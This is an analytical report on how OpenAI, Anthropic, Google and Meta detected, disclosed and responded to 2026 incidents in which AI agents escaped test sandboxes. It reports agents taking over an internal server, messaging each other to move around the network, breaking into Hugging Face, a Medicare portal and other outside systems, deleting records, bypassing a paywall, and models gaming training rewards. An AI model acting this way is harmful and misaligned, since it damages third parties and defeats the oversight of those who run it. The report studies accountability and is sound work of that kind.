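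If the sources are right, OpenAI deliberately withheld information rather than disclosing it late. This was easier to defend than a similar decision in 2026 would have been, because OpenAI's silence left no outsider with an unpatched vulnerability in their own systems and, as a private company, it did not have a listed company's reporting duties.

The decision not to call law enforcement is harder to defend. Executives judged that the hacker was probably not linked to a foreign government, but they did not ask the agencies best placed to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, had warned that its security could not keep out state-backed spies.

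In 2023, OpenAI's executives based their reasoning on whether anyone outside the company had lost something. By that standard, OpenAI owed prompt notice to every organisation its agents broke into in 2026.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the July attack. Most of the agents involved were being tested on their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated sandbox to keep them off the open internet. The report shows that staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks before the attack.

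| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software server | On-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the server down |
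| 6 July | | Reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |

Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response, Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The reference to hindsight is too generous to the decision of 27 June, because responders already knew that day that agents were using an internal server to pass each other messages and move around the network, and they let it continue.

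The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is harder to judge. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, so they had some reason to think the tests were safe. But agents had just taken over a server in the environment meant to contain them, and OpenAI spent only two days on the problem before restarting the tests. The agents got back on the internet the day after the restart.

According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand at the time that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Some of their responders had found the messages more than a week earlier, which looks like a failure to pass information up to the leaders.

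*OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO on 8 June, so the company had an unusually strong reason to avoid embarrassment that summer. An engineer on call was probably not thinking about the IPO. More plausibly, stopping a test would obviously have meant losing work, while the risk of letting it run seemed remote. Commercial pressure can shape that kind of judgment without anyone mentioning investors, but the report doesn't establish that it did.

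### Telling Hugging Face and the public

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about another hacking test, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents gained further control over OpenAI's own systems.

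On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its own agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

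Counting from 11 July, the detection lag was nine days. The notice lag was less than one day, which is as fast as anyone could reasonably ask. But the quick notice is weak evidence that OpenAI is habitually open, because Hugging Face already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. Discovery was so likely that even a company that cared only about money would have had good reason to disclose. Still, OpenAI staff first contacted Hugging Face about the credentials before they learned what its investigators had found, so fear of exposure doesn't explain that first message.

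According to Buie-Moltz, the announcement of 21 July said that several models had found an unknown flaw, escaped their internet restrictions and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Timnit Gebru's complaint that it underplayed an attack was mainly about tone. The August report added the warnings since May, the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, which were more awkward. It also disclosed that the agents had misused an account at an unnamed company and a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud provider.

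OpenAI's first announcement described the failure mostly as something the models did, but the facts it released later put more of the blame on decisions by its staff. OpenAI may have released the facts in this order to protect itself, or because it announced the attack a day after discovering its own part in it and then spent five weeks reading logs. The incident records from 27 June and 5 July already existed in July, but someone still had to connect them with the attack.

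In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*) and described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Such language also advertises how capable the models are, so it may have done the company little harm. OpenAI's report dealt with technical lessons and left a review of how the company responds to such incidents for later. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate review of the agents' behaviour.

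### The Medicare break-in

The Australian record is more detailed because the government released its correspondence. On 23 November, government services minister Katy Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. The timeline below comes from Information Age's account of those documents, supplemented by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian and others.

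| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the weakness is real and securing the portal |
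| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the break-in |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, tells the public |

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. It had been asked to research medical spending, not to test anyone's security. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

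OpenAI's five-paragraph email named the affected page and outlined what the model had done. OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. If so, the email gave little detail after four weeks. OpenAI's later review also contradicted the email's statement about credentials.

The email also came 15 days after the Hugging Face report, in which OpenAI promised clearer rules on who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or notify affected parties. When the report came out, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks. The report covered a different incident, so leaving Medicare out did not make it false, and the people who wrote it may not have known about the break-in. But by 26 August somebody senior at OpenAI was thinking about when to notify the victims of its agents, and the company had still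 not notified Services Australia.

The agents targeted more than Medicare. Bot Mutiny counted four Australian government systems that they reached in June. By the October hearing, Information Age put the total at five or more federal and state websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice about a sixth.

The government was slow too. The National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, like the prime minister's office, heard about the break-in only after nine days. The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready to. Services Australia took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details after the company offered a briefing, so an earlier email to the same mailbox might also have gotten a slow response.

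These delays did less harm than OpenAI's. Staff were already securing the portal on 14 September, whereas the agency could do nothing about the weakness during the 29 days when only OpenAI knew of it. But officials' worry about who would speak first suggests that they, like companies, care about how and when bad news comes out.

### Kwon's explanation

Jason Kwon flew to Sydney to answer for this on 6 October. He told the committee that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to the organisations affected. He blamed the novelty of the situation and said the company should have told them much sooner.

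He also called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". He may have meant to reassure the committee, but the remark makes the delay harder to excuse, since a simple break-in should take less time to understand. Services Australia's own team confirmed the weakness four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between. OpenAI had the advantage of a record of what its agent did.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately from now on and send them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said it was reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025. The August report had been less definite. It referred to notifying affected parties "where appropriate", so OpenAI could still wait a month if it judged that appropriate. Kwon's promise to a parliamentary committee is easier to hold the company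 to, though there is no penalty for breaking it.

His best evidence of improvement was that the company notified New South Wales within 48 hours, although that figure comes from his own testimony and the notice followed Albanese's public rebuke. It shows that the company can act within two days when it wants to, which weakens any claim that four weeks of checking were unavoidable.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have informed the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This was easy for a rival to say, because Anthropic said it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites.

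OpenAI had apologised in writing a week earlier, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI offered a task force with independent Australian experts, technical help and credits for cyber defence. The offer was useful to Australia, but it is hard to count as a sacrifice because credits usually cost a company less than cash and can bring in new users.

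### Pauses, a shelved model and new rules

The pauses, which cost more, affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This stage had produced much of the behaviour that went wrong.

| Measure | When it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stop to all work with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | 25 July | No restart reported |
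| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Over after two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | In force by 18 August | Restarted 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* |
| Pause in training and internal use of the most capable models | 20 September | Ended 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No release reported |

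OpenAI introduced the August measures because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A new monitoring system also added about 20% to the computing used to run the models it watched.

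The size of these costs is unclear. OpenAI's search for past incidents cost more than $500,000 a day, only roughly 0.5% of its revenue. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* links to a report that the company's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Idle research teams and a delayed launch probably cost much more than the search.

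August's pauses followed weeks of bad publicity, so self-interest could explain them as well as caution could.

OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of caution for its own sake. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start at 20 September, four days before Albanese made the Medicare break-in public. The reports give no sign that an outsider had noticed the new escape. OpenAI knew by then that Services Australia had received its email, so it could expect more attention soon. Even so, a company trying to hide the new incident would not have drawn attention to it by stopping work.

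OpenAI was slower to announce the end of the pause. It resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those 22 days, which included the day of Kwon's testimony, people who had read about the pause had little reason to think it was over. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for some of the fixes, because METR and Redwood had not verified its repairs to weaknesses they had found in an earlier review.

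OpenAI's clearest commercial sacrifice was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety evaluations. The company had planned to release it to the public in October. Releasing it so soon after the summer's attacks would have been reckless, which limits how much credit OpenAI deserves, but the company still gave up a chance to respond to rivals that were releasing new models at the time.

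OpenAI also changed its rules for stopping an agent. The new monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June staff knew that the alert was real and let the test continue. If they had followed the new rule then, they would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

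OpenAI also said it planned to grade incidents by severity, name the teams responsible for each kind, and revise its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous capability requires. These changes would address the failure to pass information upwards in June if staff follow them when a deadline is close.

### The funding round and the flotation

OpenAI was looking for money for much of this period. The figures below are what news outlets reported, often from anonymous sources.

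| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Files confidentially for a flotation; last valued at $852 billion |
| 16 September | Considers itself worth $1.5 trillion, while investors offer $1.2 trillion |
| Late September | Seeks $30 billion at $1.4 trillion |
| 23 October | Seeks $30 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| Early November | Seeks $20 billion and has secured $11 billion |
| 1 December | Has not completed the round; expects to float in the first half of 2027 |

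The September valuations come from *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), the November figures from *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (The Paypers, 2026), and the December position from *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Reports attribute the fall in OpenAI's valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion to causes other than the incidents. Rai (2026), in *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, lists a fall in technology shares, doubts about spending on data centres, and investors who had already put large sums into AI. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Funding Target Cut By $10 Billion As AI Slumps* adds competition from Anthropic's flotation. Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares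 also sold for less than early hopes. The incidents may have made investors more cautious, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other causes.

A lower valuation in a private round also costs existing shareholders less than the drop in the headline figure. If OpenAI raises $30 billion, new investors get about 2.1% of the company at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and about 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. The additional share is worth about $3 billion, while the valuation falls by $150 billion. Saving $3 billion is still a good reason to keep bad news quiet for a month, and a low price could also hurt a later public offering and the value of employees' shares.

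In September Sam Altman ruled out a flotation in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" because the company needed more time to work on safety. Safety may have been one of his reasons, but the decision also suited OpenAI in other ways. The company had said in June, before any of the incidents became public, that a flotation might take a while because some of its plans would be easier as a private company, so waiting may not have been much of a sacrifice. Staying private also means that OpenAI doesn't have to describe its incidents in public securities filings.

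### Testing the explanations

OpenAI's notices to different organisations allow a rough comparison between incidents that were more and less likely to come out anyway.

| Recipient | When OpenAI knew | Notice lag | Reason of its own to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | 5 July | 1 day | OpenAI used the faulty software and needed a repair |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | Less than a day | Hugging Face was already investigating |
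| Services Australia | By 12 August | At least 29 days | None apparent |
| New South Wales | Unknown | Within 48 hours, according to Kwon | The prime minister had criticised the last delay |

OpenAI gave notice quickly in the three cases where speed served its own interests and slowly in the one where it did not. A company protecting its value would behave this way. But the JFrog and Hugging Face cases were also emergencies, since agents were attacking systems at the time or had done so shortly before. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in among billions of agent runs almost two months after it happened, so it may have seemed less urgent. Four notices are too few to tell whether self-interest or urgency explains the difference.

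OpenAI's ignorance can explain only the delay of up to 55 days in detecting the incidents. It is a weaker excuse for the Hugging Face attack than for the Medicare break-in, because staff had seen agents misbehave in hacking tests since May. Stopping those tests might not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because that agent was doing web research.

The investigation explains at most part of the wait. OpenAI had a lot of data to search and may have been dealing with many affected organisations at once. But the email it eventually sent was short, concerned one portal, and contained a claim it later had to correct. Services Australia needed only four days to confirm the weakness.

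The evidence better fits the explanation that staff saw the matter as a technical one. The security team wrote the email, sent it to a mailbox for security flaws and treated it much like the report to JFrog. This explains the channel and the bland tone, but not the delay, because OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog within a day. Guardian Australia also reported that lawyers had joined the drafting, which makes the explanation less convincing from that point on.

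If OpenAI delayed its notice of the break-in to protect its value, the launch of Astra fits the dates better than the funding round does. Investors had until 30 October to commit, so a company hiding the break-in from them would have waited at least another 50 days. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, and emailed the notice a week later. Altman had met Richard Marles two days before the launch, and the break-in did not come up. But a launch also takes up the time of security staff and lawyers, so the notice could have waited until after it without anyone deciding to hold it back.

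OpenAI most likely gave the Medicare notice a low priority because waiting would not harm the company. This explanation doesn't require a plan to conceal the break-in, and it fits the company's decision to report something that might never have come out. Services Australia was just as exposed whether or not the delay was deliberate. An investigator would need OpenAI's own messages from 12 August to 10 September to establish whether executives chose the delay, but the documents tabled in Canberra came from the government.

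## How Anthropic, Google and Meta handled their 2026 incidents

Anthropic, Google and Meta also had AI incidents in 2026. The most material is available on Anthropic, because it published long accounts of what its models had done and then had to describe itself to investors in an IPO filing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to give more capable models stronger safeguards, and to hold back any model it found too risky until those safeguards were ready. Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls the policy the first of its kind. The policy was voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it.

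The first commitment Anthropic dropped was a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards before it had a model that needed the third. It had published only part of that definition when it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

The bigger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, reports that Anthropic entirely removed its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes a narrower change, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of public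 but nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says many of these goals will need large company-wide efforts.

Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors would presumably rather back a company that is free to keep training, but the timing is weak evidence that one event caused the other. The new position also has a respectable argument for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that holds back alone loses if it is level with a determined racer, but can do so safely if it has a lead. Even so, Anthropic gave up its firmest promise five months before it told the public about any of the incidents below.

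### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic started looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, a Claude model was supposed to break into a fictional target in a sealed environment. Irregular, a testing partner, had built the environments, but they were still connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

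One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. A third broke into an unrelated company's application.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, although it had not managed to reach one of them by 30 July. The gap between identifying the incidents and giving notice was three days, compared with at least 29 for OpenAI's Medicare break-in. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went undetected for between 85 and 114 days.

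The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents, so its notice to them is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face, which was already investigating. But Irregular also had to know about the incidents, so Anthropic could not have counted on keeping them secret. OpenAI's announcement had also made an admission easier, because Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder. It did this in a list of differences at the end of its post.

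In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that its models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew this claim in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Its researchers had tested those beliefs by showing the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas during the run the model had clearly said so at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11%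 to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

In July Anthropic had also been reassured by the third model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. In most reruns the model carried on, so the researchers now think it may have stopped the first time by chance. The September assessment added that the model that attacked the company with the familiar name had deleted records, a fact Anthropic had left out in July.

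Anthropic's first account therefore made the company look better than the facts justified, as Cruise's had. Unlike Cruise, Anthropic corrected its account within weeks and published the evidence against itself. It blamed the error on its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible after a one-week review. But it could have published the facts quickly and waited to judge its models until it had tested them.

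The July search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to investigate. They included a fourth incident, in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed this in September and said it had notified everyone affected, but did not say when. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

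The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported one other incident, and Anthropic reported another itself. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran evaluations in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026). AISI reported this on 4 August. On 25 October, Anthropic said that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorisation to get aggregate voter counts from the state of Georgia.

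Anthropic was less forthcoming with Congress. Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to the company on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic was about to disclose a fourth, so it may have left this unanswered only because it was still searching. He had also asked how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, and it is harder to find an innocent reason for not answering that.

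A single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, and neither could METR. But Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, which is much more than most companies offer an investigator. Anthropic negotiated the terms of this access, which was initially for eight weeks.

Casar's best point was that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The company had conceded in July that live monitoring, or closer reading of transcripts and network logs, could have exposed the problem sooner. It did not know about the incidents for three months partly because it had not been watching, and it began to look only after a rival's failure became news.

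### Google and Meta

Google's incident happened during a test in May. The company confirmed it in September, after a newspaper had reported it. It is unknown when Google learned of the incident or when it told anyone affected, so the delay between the two could have been a day or several months.

Google had an obvious occasion to disclose its May test between 21 July and 5 August, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents. Either it already knew about the test and did not speak up, or it was slower than Anthropic to find its own incident. This does not mean Google hid the incident from the people affected, whom it may have told privately, and one test would hardly be material to a company of Alphabet's size. But the public learned of the test because of a newspaper, so Google's later confirmation is little evidence of what it would have disclosed voluntarily.

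Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, six days after Anthropic's post. The date of the incident itself is unknown. Meta blamed a testing partner, and this explanation may well be true, since all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in environments built by one partner. But a developer chooses its partners and decides what to check before giving them a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic also pointed to a misunderstanding with its partner, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

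Meta also delayed the release of a model in its Muse series. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. The delay may have been prudent, but he used it to argue against a broader slowdown that could have cost Meta more. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model hurts it less than it would hurt Anthropic.

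| Incident | When it happened | Company learned | Affected parties told | Public heard | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August, according to its account of the search | Unknown | September | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | AISI |
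| Claude and the Georgia voter counts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 October | Anthropic |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | A newspaper |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta |

Anthropic has the most rows in the table, but the table contains only incidents that someone disclosed or leaked, so the count doesn't show which developer is the most dangerous or the most honest. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the same warning about their own study, whose main groups of cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more incidents than a company that searches a few thousand, and it is unknown how hard Google and Meta looked. Even in its large search, Anthropic was looking for serious cases, so the number of minor ones is also unknown.

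### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after its first disclosure. It had suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation had resumed under stricter rules, as had most of the training. Some high-risk environments still needed human review.

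The same post revealed earlier interruptions. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the task. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairing them.

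Anthropic had some evidence that faulty training environments affect how a model behaves. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of them, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree.

In April, Anthropic also began a security drive that took priority over other work, because it worried that its models had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to steal. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. The drive's one large gap was testing by outside partners, where the incidents occurred.

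### The flotation filing

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its flotation filing to the SEC on 1 June and published the filing on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. All its disclosures from July to October therefore came while it was preparing to sell shares. It had equally strong motives to avoid bad news in those months and to make sure none came out just after investors had paid.

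The risk factors took up about 94 pages, more than in the confidential version that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had already disclosed in its own posts most of the failures that Reuters, reporting on the filing, called "previously undisclosed". NDTV republished the Reuters report as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

| Detail in the filing | What Anthropic had published before |
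|---|---|
| Four models reached real outside systems | The same, in September |
| Sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours | The same, in September |
| A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake | The same, on 30 July |
| No sign that models coordinated or evaded oversight | The same, in September |
| Suspended evaluations and paused training environments | The same, on 31 August |
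| One model used a stored password to take control of an outside system, changed its settings and saw a person's private data | A one-line summary in September that a model had broken into third parties |
| Preparation for theft delayed the training of a new base model by more than a month | The security drive, but not this delay, on 31 August |
| Pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its rivals | No comparable warning in the 31 August post |

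The clearest addition is the delay to pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic told investors that it had waited so that it could better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. In August it had said that researchers had moved from pre-training to security, which suggested a delay but did not confirm one. The delay may have been part of the April drive, but the Reuters report does not date it.

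Legal liability may have led Anthropic to disclose this when it had not done so in its voluntary posts. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of catastrophe had few consequences for the company and was even useful as marketing, whereas it is legally liable for statements in a prospectus. The law supports this distinction, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a registration statement that omits a material fact it had to contain, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Section 11 goes further than the main antifraud rule, under which the Supreme Court has ruled out claims for pure omissions.

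SEC staff may also have influenced Anthropic's discussion of risks. During the confidential review, staff can ask a company to expand that discussion, and Anthropic amended its draft five times before publishing it. The National Law Review cautions that companies also make such changes for their own reasons.

Liability seems to have led to the disclosure of a business cost, a month's delay, which matters to someone buying shares. The voluntary publications revealed far more about what the models did. In September, without any prompting from the SEC, Anthropic explained at length whether a model had ignored signs that its victim was real, which matters more to the model's next victim. Anthropic also made the embarrassing admission in its August risk report that it had not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran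 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, since they can be sued for leaving one out but rarely for including one that never materialises. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic warned that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought that the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. An investor who read only the filing would have known about the delay but understood the incidents less well than a reader of the September post.

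### Safety or self-protection?

The pauses look like sacrifices if only the lost time is counted. thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. If delaying the new model set the whole business back by one month, Anthropic would lose roughly $650 million in revenue for each month it stayed behind. This estimate is high, because existing models would keep winning customers.

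Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so a theft that took 1% off its value would have cost shareholders $15 billion, nearly twice a full year of those losses. A purely selfish company could easily have made the same decision. Stolen weights would also endanger the public, because the thief could run the model without safeguards. The delay served both interests, so it is not evidence of which one Anthropic put first.

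The work in February and April is better evidence of caution than the pauses in July and August. Anthropic stopped or slowed training over faults that outsiders couldn't see, and none of them was asking it to. But a model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product, and Anthropic described this work only in August, when it had to account for its incidents. The later pauses came after OpenAI's announcement, while a flotation was under way, and continuing the same tests at the risk of another break-in would have been reckless by any standard.

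A more telling sacrifice would cost a lot of revenue and mainly protect outsiders. The nearest candidate involves an internal model that Anthropic called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as saying that the company had no current plans to release the model and was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than in earlier assessments. That is a weaker commitment than deciding not to release it, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic had not committed to pausing internally.

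Anthropic was also in a hurry to sell. A day after its post about the pauses, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models that were less likely to refuse legitimate requests and intervened 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The release was not necessarily careless, because needless refusals are a nuisance to doctors and scientists. But METR had not yet investigated the summer's incidents, and in his second letter, a day after the release, Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back deployments until METR had done so.

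The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic accepted real costs when safety also served its own interests. There is no clear case of it putting public safety ahead of those interests. That may be because the two rarely conflicted in 2026, as investors had their own reasons to want secure models.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite four disclosed break-ins and 94 pages of risks. The sale raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this beat the record SpaceX had set in June. The shares began trading on 19 November and rose by more than 34% on the first day. This suggests that managers who stay quiet to protect a flotation may overestimate the harm that candour would do.

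That day Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting embedded outside evaluators, and the rest of its pacing plan depended on the whole industry. The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant decisions about particular models and the filing concerned the overall speed of development. If he meant more, he was restoring much of the pledge that Anthropic had weakened in February, but in a message after the stock market debut rather than in its written policy.

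## Lobbying by AI companies and what governments stand to lose

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want binding rules for AI. They also employ lobbyists, and some of their executives and investors fund election campaigns. If a company supported rules in public but fought them in private, that would be good evidence that it was protecting itself. But most lobbying is private, so outsiders have to rely on news reports, spending disclosures and the positions companies take on particular bills.

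### A study of 100 news articles

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms by which AI companies might bring this about, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and complaining of unfair treatment. They based the list on earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and on news stories that seven experts discussed weekly for more than ten months.

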